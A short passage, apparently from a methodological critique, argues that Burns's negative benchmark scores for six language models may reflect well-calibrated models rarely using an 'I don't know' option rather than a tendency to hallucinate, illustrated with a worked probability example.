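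Burns adapted 12 benchmarks to the score and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero, which Burns takes as evidence of a strong tendency to hallucinate. But a well-calibrated model can also score below zero if it rarely abstains. In another of Burns's examples, a model assigns 26% probability to the right answer, about 24% to each of the three wrong ones and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.47. If it is right about a quarter of the time on such questions, it is well calibrated and has only failed to use the abstention option. To distinguish that failure from overconfidence, we would also need the model's probabilities without the option, which Kumaran and colleagues recorded before they offered their models a way to abstain.
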